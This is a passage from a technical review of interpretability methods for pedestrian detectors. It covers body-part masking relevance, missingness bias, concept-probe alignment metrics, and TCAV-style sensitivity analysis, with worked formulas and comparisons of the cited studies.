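2. Each part $i$ gets a random presence value $\pi_i$ between 0 (completely hidden) and 1 (fully visible). Values in between make the part partly transparent.
3. The detector runs on the altered image, and the analyst scores how well it found the pedestrian.
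4. After many repetitions, a linear regression estimates how much each part's visibility contributes to the score.

The score in step 3 combines the confidence $c$ of the best-fitting box $P$ with its overlap with the labelled box $G$:

$$q = c \cdot \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

A box with confidence 0.9 that covers exactly the upper half of the label gets $0.9 \times 0.67 = 0.6$. This scoring reduces the problem with badly placed boxes in Galdi and Giot's results, because such a box lowers the score without counting as a complete miss.

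The regression in step 4 fits the formula

$$q \approx r_0 + r_1 \pi_1 + \dots + r_k \pi_k$$

and $r_i$ is the relevance of part $i$. If the torso has a relevance of 0.3, hiding it completely should lower the score by 0.3.

The standard way to choose the combinations is KernelSHAP. It hides each part completely or not at all and weights the results so that the regression estimates Shapley values. A part's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the parts. Günder and colleagues instead draw the presence values from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\pi^{\alpha-1}(1-\pi)^{\beta-1}$. They set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so most values are close to 0 or 1 and the average is 0.67. They want an average above one half because the detector often finds nothing when too little of a person is visible, and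 a long run of zeros gives no information about individual parts.

They tested RetinaNet, a general detector design, after training it on EuroCity Persons, the street-image dataset that Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data also comes from. They used the 100 largest pedestrians, though BodyPix couldn't divide two of them into parts properly. The torso and face came out as the most relevant parts. Beta sampling gave fairly stable results after 64 altered images per pedestrian, while KernelSHAP needed more and sometimes never stabilized.

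Viewpoint is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement about the upper body, because the cameras were at street level and artificial hiding still pointed to the upper body. The way the researchers hid the parts, or the comparison they made, is a more likely explanation, but we can't rule out much from one detector and 98 unusually large pedestrians.

Beta sampling saves less with the coarsest division of the body, which has six parts. Each part is either visible or hidden, so there are only $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and an analyst could test all of them instead of drawing 64 random samples. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested every combination in this way for image classifiers that identify types of ship, dividing each ship into six parts. With 14 parts there are 16,384 combinations, so sampling becomes much more useful.

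Trying every combination would also show whether the parts' effects add up, as the regression assumes. Suppose a detector needs either a head or a torso but not both. Hiding one changes nothing and hiding both makes the detector miss the person, yet the regression would give each part a moderate relevance. A safety engineer needs to know about this kind of backup because it determines who the detector will miss. For ships, Mohammad and Younis found that single parts explained 63% of the variation in the classifier's behaviour, and single parts and pairs together explained 80%. A purely additive score would leave out the 17 percentage points that the pairs added.

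Günder and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. BodyPix needs sharp images of people, so it fails on the distant pedestrians who matter most for braking. It also can't separate people in a group, so hiding one person's arms hides everyone's arms in the same bounding box. A later version, *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* (Günder, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), demonstrates the method on images from the driving simulator CARLA and proposes it for comparing detectors. Simulated images can come with exact labels, so BodyPix is no longer needed.

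### When the patch itself causes the drop

All these experiments share a problem that better outlines won't solve. Hiding a part also adds something to the image, such as a flat rectangle or a patch of coloured noise. The detector's training images probably didn't include a person with a beige block for a chest, so a drop in its score could be caused by either the missing chest or the block.

Medical images show how serious this can be. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly recognized a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" was systematic, and it appeared even when they avoided blacking out the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. Somebody measuring the importance of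 those irrelevant areas by hiding them would have concluded that they were essential to the diagnosis.

The choice of filling also affected Günder and colleagues' results for pedestrians. The torso's relevance was significantly higher when they covered it with noise than when they filled it in from its surroundings. The pedestrians, the detector and the body part were the same, so at least some of the difference must come from the filling. Galdi and Giot used only one kind of filling, so we can't tell from their figures how much a different one would have changed the result.

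The bias also depends on how much of the image the analyst covers, as Sridhar and colleagues point out, which is another reason to distrust a comparison between a small head patch and a patch over half the body. Galdi and Giot's comparison of the two halves is safer, but the bias may still differ between them. A plain block over somebody's legs looks a little like a low wall or the side of a car, and the training images show many people behind those, whereas a block that hides the head and chest above a pair of walking legs looks like almost nothing on a street.

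Mohammad and Younis tried to measure the effect of the editing. Instead of covering part of a ship, they replaced it with the same part from another ship. If the donor was a different type of ship, the classifier's output might change because a relevant feature was gone or because the edit had left visible seams. They therefore made the same swap with a donor of the same type, which leaves similar seams but preserves the type. In 18% of cases on average, swapping one part between types changed whether the classifier was right. After they subtracted the effect of the same-type swaps, 6 percentage points remained. About two-thirds of the parts' apparent importance therefore came from the editing and from ordinary differences between ships of one type.

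A similar control for pedestrians would replace a woman's legs with another pedestrian's legs. If the score dropped nearly as far as it did with a painted patch, the missing legs could hardly explain the drop. Mohammad and Younis warn that their method doesn't yet suit people, because a person's parts, unlike a ship's, move and change shape. Swapping legs convincingly would require matching pose, viewpoint and clothing. This would be easier with simulated pedestrians, since the simulator can render the same pose with different legs.

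Other remedies also have drawbacks. Filling the masked area with realistic content makes the image less strange, but the program that generates the content may add cues of its own. Retraining the detector on images with patches makes it less sensitive to them, but the retrained detector is not the one that will go into the car. Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting only the network's outputs, using a small linear model trained to map the outputs on masked images back to those on the originals. They tested this on medical classifiers. For a detector with the single class "pedestrian", the correction would amount to scaling and shifting the confidence score. It could compensate for a general drop caused by patches, but it would also remove some of the drop caused by missing body parts, because its training doesn't separate the two.

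Analysts could avoid a visible patch by changing the activations instead of the pixels, but they would then have to interpret the activations again. If they stay with images, the most useful test for driving may be the least artificial one, in which a simulator renders the same pedestrian in the open, beside a parked car and behind it. The car appears in both of the last two images, so its presence alone can't explain a difference between them. This test would measure how well the detector finds pedestrians when a parked car hides their legs, as happens on real streets. It couldn't isolate the torso, because few objects on ordinary streets hide a person's torso and leave everything else in view.

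## Does a probe find the body part it is named after?

A probe is named after its training labels, so an analyst who trains one on pictures with labelled legs calls it a leg probe and reads its output as "leg here". But training only makes the probe reproduce the labels, and it can do that with any cue that accompanies legs in the training pictures, such as trousers, pavement or the presence of a person. Concept alignment is the degree to which a probe responds to the intended concept rather than to things that occur with it.

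Suppose an analyst tests a probe that gives one answer per image on 100 pictures with visible legs and 100 without. Pavement appears in 90 of the pictures with legs and in 30 of the others. A probe that responds only to pavement gets 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 pictures right, an accuracy of 80%. Testing it on new pictures from the same collection doesn't reveal that it ignores legs, because legs and pavement tend to appear together there too.

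*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) distinguishes a linear probe that can't detect the concept in the activations from one that detects something merely correlated with it. The second failure is more harmful because the probe performs well, so the analyst has no reason to look further, whereas she would notice the first from the probe's poor performance.

### Probes trained without the concept

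To find out how far such cues can carry a probe, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They chose 148 kinds of object from the Broden images, including horses, cars and buildings, and trained an ordinary probe for each on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Then they trained a second probe for each object without using a single picture of it. For "horse", the procedure was:

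1. Run the ordinary horse probe on a large pool of pictures that contain no horse.
2. Collect 50 pictures that the probe wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 pictures from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new pictures, half of which really show a horse.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary probes beat guessing by 31 percentage points, and the probes trained without any examples of their concept still beat it by 24.

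The two vectors for each object also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees), compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious cues and that accuracy does not reliably measure alignment.

They also subtracted the shared direction from the ordinary vector:

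$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_{\text{ordinary}} - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v_{\text{ordinary}})\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

where $v_{\text{fp}}$ is the vector trained on false positives and both vectors have length 1. To see what a vector stands for, they adjusted a random picture step by step until its activations pointed in the vector's direction. For "car", the ordinary vector produced vegetation and pieces of road as well as car-like shapes. After the subtraction, the vegetation and road were much less prominent.

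These results are a serious warning, but they don't mean that three-quarters of a probe's success comes from the background. A picture that a probe mistakes for a horse may well show a cow, whose legs and hide resemble a horse's, so the second probe could have learned some horse features from pictures without horses. The vectors are also similar partly because the researchers picked false positives that scored high on the first vector. This pushes the second vector towards the first, whatever the first one represents.

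### Three kinds of alignment metric

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to use alongside accuracy. For **hard accuracy**, they replace the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that don't contain the object. A probe that relies on pasture to detect horses should fail when the horse is on a beach.

The **segmentation score** measures where the probe's evidence comes from. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so the analyst can split its total into one contribution $\phi(p)$ for each position $p$. The score is the share of the positive contributions that fall on the labelled object, averaged over $N$ pictures:

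$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{p \text{ on object}} \phi_i^+(p)}{\sum_{p} \phi_i^+(p)}$$

Here $\phi_i^+$ is the contribution in picture $i$ with negative values set to zero. If the positive contributions in a picture add up to 10 and those on the horse add up to 2, that picture scores 0.2.

For **augmentation robustness**, the researchers change a picture in a way that leaves the concept in place. They mirror it, remove its colour, add noise or swap the background. If $\Delta z$ is the resulting change in the activations and $v$ the concept vector with length 1, then

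$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

The score is 1 if the change is always at right angles to the concept vector, so that it doesn't affect the probe's output.

The table compares image probes, which are trained to detect whether a picture contains the object, with location probes, which are trained to mark where it is. "Shared weights" means a probe's weight for each activation map is the same at every position. The mixed probe averages an image probe and a location probe. All figures are averages over five repetitions.

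| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Image, shared weights | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Location | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Location, shared weights | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, shared weights | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The drop in the first row, from 83% to 55%, is more direct evidence against ordinary probes than the experiment with false positives. The probe was barely better than guessing when the object stayed in place and the background changed. But some of the drop may come from the fixed threshold. If unfamiliar backgrounds lower every score by the same amount, the probe will miss most objects even though it still scores pictures with the object higher than pictures without it.

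The other two metrics need a baseline. A probe whose evidence is spread evenly over the picture gets a segmentation score equal to the share of the picture that the object covers. A score of 0.23 would therefore be poor for objects that fill a quarter of the picture but good for objects that fill a twentieth. A high robustness score is even easier to get. At the usual image size, the layer has 2,048 maps with 7 by 7 positions, or about 100,000 activations. With that many activations, a randomly chosen vector is almost at right angles to any change and would score about 0.997, higher than every probe in the table. A high robustness score is therefore informative only if the probe also finds the object.

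### Do labelled locations solve the problem?

People who use probes for body parts can reasonably reply that the probes that did worst on new backgrounds learned only whether a picture contained an object. Schwalbe's 2021 probes predict which pixels show a leg and use the same weights at every position, and this design has the highest hard accuracy in the table. Its location labels also provide useful counterexamples, since the pavement beside a leg and the torso above it both count as "not leg".

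This makes it unlikely that her leg probes respond mainly to pavement. But the objects that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested can appear without their usual surroundings, whereas a leg nearly always appears with the rest of a person. Changing the background moves the whole person to a new scene, with the torso still above the leg and the shoe still below it. A probe that responds to people, or to their lower bodies, passes that test easily.

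A probe that marks the right pixels may still not be detecting the body part it is named after. Because deep layers are coarse, the activations at someone's knee also carry information about the hips and the ground. A probe could therefore mark the knee because there is a torso above it, and it would then mark the same place even if a long coat or a car hid the knee.

By a rough calculation, Schwalbe's best leg scores for detectors, between 0.20 and 0.33, are too high for a probe that responds to people in general but not for one that responds to the lower half of a person. She labels each leg with a line about half as long as the person is tall and 2.5% of the person's height in width, so two legs cover about 0.025 in units of height squared. An upright person whose average width is a fifth of their height covers 0.2. A probe that marks whole people would therefore have a set IoU of about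 0.13, and one that marks their lower halves about 0.25. The evidence that a probe finds the part it is named after is stronger for eyes. A probe that marked whole heads would score around 0.1, and the eye probe for Mask R-CNN reached more than 0.4.

The legs drawn in Schwalbe's labels can also extend over a car that hides the real ones. Training on these labels rewards a probe for inferring where a leg must be from the visible parts of the person, when it should detect the leg itself.

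### Choosing what is not a leg

The analyst also has to decide which pictures or pixels count as examples without the concept. Analysts usually give this much less thought than they give the concept itself. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show why it matters. One common way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the non-concept examples from those of the concept examples:

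$$v = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{non-concept}}$$

The vector depends as much on the non-concept examples as on the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues prove that FastCAV, a recent alternative, gives a vector with the same direction and exactly half the length when the two groups are equally large. A strongly regularized linear regression also comes close to this direction.

A made-up layer has three activation maps. One responds to leg shapes, one to people and one to pavement. The table gives their average activations for three groups of pictures.

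| Pictures | Leg-shape map | Person map | Pavement map |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with visible legs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Empty landscapes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People behind parked cars | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the analyst uses empty landscapes as her non-concept examples, the "leg" vector is (0.7, 0.8, 0.5), and its largest weight is on the person map. If she uses people behind parked cars, the vector is (0.7, 0, 0) and depends only on leg shapes. The angle between the two vectors is about 53 degrees, even though the detector and the pictures of legs are the same.

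Now the analyst tests the first vector on a man behind a parked car, with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. His score is

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.09$$

Pictures with visible legs average 1.58 on this vector, and empty landscapes average 0.20. With a threshold halfway between them, at 0.89, the probe detects legs in the picture of the man, although none are visible. The second vector scores the man the same as its average non-concept picture, so it correctly detects no legs. The first probe would still do very well on a test set of people and landscapes.

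Collecting more pictures doesn't solve this. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the random variation of the vector has the covariance

$$\frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{non-concept}}}{n_{\text{non-concept}}}$$

where each $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary within a group and each $n$ is the number of examples. If the person map varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, 50 examples of each give its weight a standard deviation of 0.04, and 200 of each reduce this to 0.02. Replacing the landscapes with people behind cars changes the same weight by 0.8, however many landscapes the analyst has collected.

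Probes trained as classifiers can learn more from exceptions than probes based on a difference of averages. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their classifiers improved with more training pictures, while the probes based on averages hardly did. They explain that if a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. This helps only if the training pictures contain the right exceptions, which for a leg probe must include people whose legs are out of sight.

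Schnoor and colleagues also manipulated concept vectors in a small image classifier so that a concept appeared to favour or oppose whichever classes they chose. This worst case doesn't measure how much an analyst's ordinary choice of pictures would change a vector. Their experiments used artificial data, a time-series network and this image classifier, so the size of the effect in a pedestrian detector is still unknown.

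### Training the same probe fifteen times

If training the same probe repeatedly gives a different vector each time, the analyst can't treat any one vector as the detector's concept of a leg. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens for "legs", "head" and "torso" in the general-purpose detectors YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD.

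They had no pixel labels for these parts, so they used an algorithm to find recurring activation patterns in YOLOv5s. They looked at the image patches that caused 30 of these patterns and picked three patterns whose patches seemed to show legs, heads and torsos. They saved 100 patches for each part and made each picture by pasting between one and five patches onto random coloured noise. They trained a probe for each part to distinguish its pictures from those of the other two parts, using 80 pictures per part for training and 20 for testing.

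Mikriukov and colleagues trained each probe 15 times from different starting conditions and defined stability as

$$\text{stability} = \text{average } F_1 \times \text{average cosine similarity between runs}$$

Stability is the average F1, which measures how well the probes recognize the part, multiplied by the average similarity, which measures how closely the 15 vectors agree. In SSD's best layer, the average F1 was 0.962 and the average similarity was 0.945, which gives a stability of 0.909. The best stability was 0.915 for YOLOv5s and 0.882 for Faster R-CNN.

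Probes with a separate weight for every activation map and position were much less stable than the probes above, which have one weight per map. Their best values were 0.626 for YOLOv5s, 0.647 for Faster R-CNN and 0.712 for SSD. In one layer of YOLOv5s, these larger probes had an average F1 of 0.941, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.664, an angle of 48 degrees. Very different vectors can evidently work almost equally well on the same pictures, so a good score alone doesn't identify a particular direction as the detector's "leg". Probes with one weight per position and none for the individual maps did worst and could hardly distinguish the parts, which supports the view that the information lies in the mixture of maps.

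Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using at least 40 to 60 pictures per concept, since 80 usually gave only slightly better results.

These are good results for small probes with shared weights, the kind that Schwalbe uses. They show less about alignment, because a probe that responds to pavement can find the same pavement direction 15 times. The test pictures were also easy. They came from the same 100 patches per part as the training pictures, so a patch could appear in both unless the researchers separated the patches first. The probes had to tell body parts apart on random noise, such as legs from heads, but never a leg from a lamppost or a person with visible legs from one without.

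One advantage of the noise is that it removes most of the street and most of the person, so a probe can't rely on the torso to find the legs. Testing such a probe on real photographs of people with visible and hidden legs would show whether it also works there.

### Looking for legs in other detectors

An analyst can compare leg vectors from two detectors by looking at what they respond to in the same pictures. She can't copy a vector from one detector to the other, because the detectors may have different numbers of activation maps, and map 17 in one doesn't correspond to map 17 in the other.

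Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) studied the same three detector types in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*. They used an algorithm to find ten recurring patterns in a layer of each detector, marked the image regions where each pattern was active, and measured how much the regions from different detectors overlapped. When they inspected the best-matching patterns, they found patterns for "legs", "head" and "background" in all three detectors. Other patterns had no counterpart or no meaning the researchers could name.

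Results were cleaner on portraits of celebrities, where five patterns per detector matched one to one: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. Portraits are much more alike than everyday photographs, which makes recurring patterns easier to find. Mikriukov and colleagues also found that similar concepts tend to appear at a similar relative depth, for example about halfway through each network, however many layers it has.

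The leg pattern is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one architecture. It is also better evidence than three supervised probes that the analyst had named in advance, because the algorithm found the pattern without being told to look for legs. But all three detectors were trained on MS COCO, and if legs tend to appear with pavement in those photographs, all three could have learned the same mixture of legs and pavement. Comparing detectors trained on different images would test alignment better.

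### One vector per image

So far, each body part has had a single vector for all images. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* describes how to compute a separate vector for each image. For instance, the researchers take one image with a labelled car and find the weights that best separate the car's pixels from the rest of the image. Repeating this for many images gives a cloud of vectors whose shape shows how uniformly the network represents cars.

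A single vector averages over this cloud. If the network represents distant cars differently from nearby ones, the cloud will have several dense regions. The researchers found separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars, and they note that even 50 to 100 training examples can average out small groups like these. In a pedestrian detector, this averaging could hide a weakness with distant legs.

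The clouds of different concepts can also overlap. In DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to relate every part of an image to every other part, one layer mixed vectors for cars, buses and trucks. Some groups also combined bicycles with motorcycles, or bears with capybaras, which DETR had not been trained to recognize. The researchers measure this mixing by purity, the share of a group that belongs to its most common concept. A group of 60 cars, 25 trucks and 15 buses has a purity of 0.6.

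Low purity can result from labelling errors as well as from the network confusing two concepts. The researchers found that such errors were a prominent cause, for example when annotators had marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. The two vectors are then nearly identical because they come from the same pixels. Schwalbe's masks for wrists and arms also share pixels, so the vectors for those two concepts would probably overlap too.

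The experiments cover whole people, vehicles and animals, but the method could also be useful for body parts. An analyst could compute one vector per leg and check whether the vectors group with those for arms, or whether the legs of people in skirts form a group that the general leg vector misses. It would be harder to draw conclusions about the influence of pavement, because each vector separates a leg from the rest of its own picture. Legs on grass and legs on asphalt should therefore have somewhat different vectors even if the network represents legs well.

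Vectors from single images are also more sensitive to small changes in the image. Replacing 1% of the pixels with black or white dots reduced the average correlation between the original and new vectors to 0.40 in one layer of DETR and 0.60 in a later one. An isolated outlier may therefore be caused by noise in the image rather than an unusual leg.

None of these studies tests the alignment of a body-part probe in a transformer detector or in a detector trained for driving. The DETR experiments concern whole objects, and the stability tests for body parts use convolutional detectors trained on everyday photographs.

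### Controls for a body-part probe

The most useful control for a leg probe is to count how often it marks the place where the legs would be in pictures of people whose legs are hidden. If it marks legs for 85% of people with visible legs and for 60% of people standing behind cars, most of its response doesn't depend on a leg being visible. The leg labels must leave out anything the car hides. The test should also include legs without a visible upper body, such as those of someone standing behind a raised van door, because a probe that responds only when a torso is visible will miss them. A simulator can produce both kinds of picture in large numbers.

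The analyst can also score the leg probe against masks for arms, torsos, whole people and the strip of ground under their feet. Larger regions can score higher because of their size, so she needs to compare each result with that of a simple mask covering the whole person. A separate probe for the ground strip is also worth training. If it does as well as the leg probe, the activations contain information about the ground that the leg probe could easily use instead of information about legs.

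Training a probe on random labels shows how well it can score when there is no concept to find. With 100 pictures and 100,000 activations per picture, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even coin tosses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their ordinary probes separated the training pictures perfectly for all 148 objects, so the training score can't show whether a probe found the concept. On new pictures, a probe trained on coin tosses should fall to 50% accuracy.

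For a probe that predicts locations, the analyst can move each leg mask to a random place on the same person and retrain the probe. Any score the retrained probe gets comes from responding to people in general, or from regularities such as people standing near the middle of the picture. The probe trained on the real leg masks has to score clearly higher than the retrained one.

Schwalbe trained probes repeatedly, as did Mikriukov and colleagues, but restarting the training on the same pictures tests only one source of variation. The analyst should also sample new pictures of legs and, following Schnoor and colleagues, change the kind of non-concept examples. If the probe's vector turns by 50 degrees when the non-concept examples change from landscapes to people behind cars, she should report that along with the score.

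A tester can also train the same probe on a copy of the detector with random weights. Random filters still respond to edges and colours, so the untrained copy will carry some information about legs. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are a second baseline, since Schwalbe's probes could read arms and legs from those as well. If the leg score is no higher for the trained detector than for the untrained copy, the probe has detected legs in the photographs without showing that the detector learned to represent them.

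## Does the detector use the body parts a probe finds?

Suppose a leg probe passes these controls. It marks visible legs but not hidden ones, and it doesn't respond to pavement. The analyst then knows that the activations contain information about legs, but not whether the detector's later layers use it.

A made-up detector shows that a probe can find a body part the detector does not use at all. One of its layers produces only two numbers per picture: $a_1$, which is 1 if a leg is visible and 0 otherwise, and $a_2$, which is 1 if there is pavement and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes the person score as $\sigma(6a_2 - 3)$.

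| Picture | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Leg probe | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on pavement | 1 | 1 | Leg | 0.95 |
| Person on grass | 1 | 0 | Leg | 0.05 |
| Empty pavement | 0 | 1 | No leg | 0.95 |
| Empty grass | 0 | 0 | No leg | 0.05 |

A probe that reads $a_1$ classifies all four pictures correctly, and its concept vector, (1, 0), has no pavement component. But $a_1$ doesn't appear in the formula for the detector's score, so changing its value wouldn't change any detections. A perfect probe score therefore can't show that the detector uses the body part the probe finds.

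A real detector with dozens of classes might likewise encode leg shapes because they help it find horses or chairs rather than people.

When the rule monitor correctly flags a missed person, a probe has found a limb where the detector reported no person. The detector may still have used the limb, which could have raised the person score from 0.1 to 0.3 and left it below the threshold. To find out, the analyst has to measure how the score responds to changes in the activations.

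### The derivative along a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known way to do this, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It measures whether the score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny step in the direction of the concept vector. Let $z$ be the activations, $v$ the concept vector with length 1, and $h$ the part of the network that turns $z$ into a raw class score, before any squashing into the range from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is

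$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(z + \epsilon v) - h(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(z) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h(z)$ lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. If it is (2, −1) and the leg vector is (0.6, 0.8), then

$$S = 2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

A step of length 0.1 towards "leg" would raise the raw score by about 0.04, even though the "leg" vector has its larger weight on an activation that lowers the score.

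In the made-up detector, the gradient of the raw score is (0, 6), so the sensitivity to the leg vector (1, 0) is zero. This is correct because the detector responds only to pavement. But if the training pictures always showed legs and pavement together, the probe might be misaligned and give a "leg" vector of (0.7, 0.7). The sensitivity would then be 4.2, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that legs strongly raise the score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can be misaligned even when its accuracy is high, so the analyst has to check alignment first.

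To get from single images to a whole class, Kim and colleagues count the images with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{images of the class with } S > 0}{\text{all images of the class}}$$

If the leg sensitivity is positive for 150 of 200 pedestrians, the score is 0.75.

Training on any two sets of pictures produces a concept vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras.

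They also tested the method on networks where they roughly knew the answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each one, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. A network could learn to recognize the object, read the caption or do both. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. The networks still recognized cabs well, so they had mostly used the cab itself. For cucumbers, some had relied on the caption. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. Fifty people used heatmaps to judge whether the object or the caption mattered more to a network, and they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

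In another experiment in the TCAV paper, with just 30 pictures per concept, "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This fits earlier work in which a network's generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Arms are not part of a dumbbell, so TCAV detected that the network really used a body part, but as a shortcut. Likewise, a high TCAV score for legs in a pedestrian detector would not show whether the detector uses them sensibly.

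The derivative describes only the effect of tiny steps. Suppose a detector's raw score is the larger of a torso value and a leg value, and a pedestrian has a torso value of 1 and a leg value of 0.9. A tiny increase in the leg value doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is zero, although the legs alone would have given the pedestrian nearly the same score. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) describes a method that moves the activations a finite distance along the concept vector and records the change in the output. In this example, raising the leg value by 0.3 would raise the score from 1 to 1.2. However, the analyst must choose the distance, and a large step can produce activations that no real image would.

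### Choosing a box and an output

A detector scores many candidate boxes, so an analyst has to choose which score to examine. In their stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues computed a separate sensitivity for each box, starting from its class score. Some detectors also score whether each box contains any object, and an analyst could start from that score instead.

A missed pedestrian has no final box to start from, so Mikriukov and colleagues have the user mark where the box should have been. They then find the discarded candidate that overlaps it best and compute the sensitivity of that candidate's score. This is probably the most useful application for safety, since it could show whether stronger leg information would have helped the detector find someone it missed.

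The detector outputs box coordinates as well as a confidence score. Legs might hardly affect the score but determine where the lower edge of the box goes, and an analyst who examined only the score would miss this.

She must also decide where in the image to make the change. For vectors with one weight per activation map, Mikriukov and colleagues average the gradient over all positions, which amounts to adding a little leg information everywhere, including the background. If this raises the score at a pedestrian's knees but lowers it in the background, the two effects can cancel out. Restricting the change to positions where a leg is visible would better match the intended question.

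The gradient can be unreliable because an almost invisible change to the image may alter it considerably. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with an average over 50 copies of the image with slight noise added, in YOLOv5s and in an image classifier. They checked how often the two agreed on the sign of a concept's influence and how far the values differed. The instability was worse in early layers, where they recommend averaging. Their detector experiment used the vectors for heads, torsos and legs, so it comes close to the test a safety engineer would want. But agreement between the two gradients doesn't show that either predicts how the detector would respond if the leg information were removed.

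### When the sign is a coin toss

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity as evidence that the network uses it. The paper criticizes how TCAV converts sensitivities into a score, which counts only their signs.

An analyst estimates the concept vector from a limited number of example pictures, so each sensitivity contains some random error. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity for one image as a normally distributed value with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The probability of a positive sign is then

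$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the sign is positive 84% of the time for 100 examples and 98% of the time for 400. With $\mu = 0$, it is positive half the time for any number of examples. Collecting more pictures makes the vector more stable but leaves the sign a coin toss. All images of a class share the same vector, so their signs can also flip together and move the whole TCAV score.

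TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one, because neither is positive. The made-up detector would therefore get a TCAV score of 0 for legs, and an analyst might mistake this for evidence that legs lower the person score.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. In the version they recommend for interpreting the result as a probability, each image contributes

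$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across possible samples of example pictures. A sensitivity of 0.4 with $\tau = 0.4$ contributes 0.84. A sensitivity of 0.004 with the same $\tau$ contributes 0.504, where the original method would have counted it as a full 1. A sensitivity of zero contributes 0.5, so the made-up detector gets a neutral score.

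Analysts had usually dealt with the noise by splitting their examples, say 400 pictures into five groups of 80, computing a vector from each group, and averaging the five TCAV scores. Each vector is then noisier because it comes from fewer pictures. Schnoor and colleagues show that a flatter version of their curve, applied to one vector from all 400 pictures, gives the same score on average with equal or lower variance. Under their model for a single image, they estimate that this reduces the variance by roughly a third.

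The new score still doesn't measure how much a concept matters. If $\tau$ falls to 0.001, the tiny sensitivity of 0.004 contributes almost 1. A score near 1 means the effect is almost certainly positive, and with enough examples even very small effects will score near 1. An engineer who needs to know whether legs change the detector's confidence by 0.01 or 0.5 points should look at the sensitivities themselves.

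Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds, using the birds' attributes as concepts. The method barely changed which concepts ranked highest, so its main benefit is a more accurate statement of uncertainty. They also computed each reference vector in two ways, from all pictures together and with each species weighted equally. The results could differ considerably, because some attributes are more common in certain species and the vector then partly represents the species. They warn that smoothing can't remove such confounding and that their score alone doesn't establish a causal effect.

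### Layers that disagree

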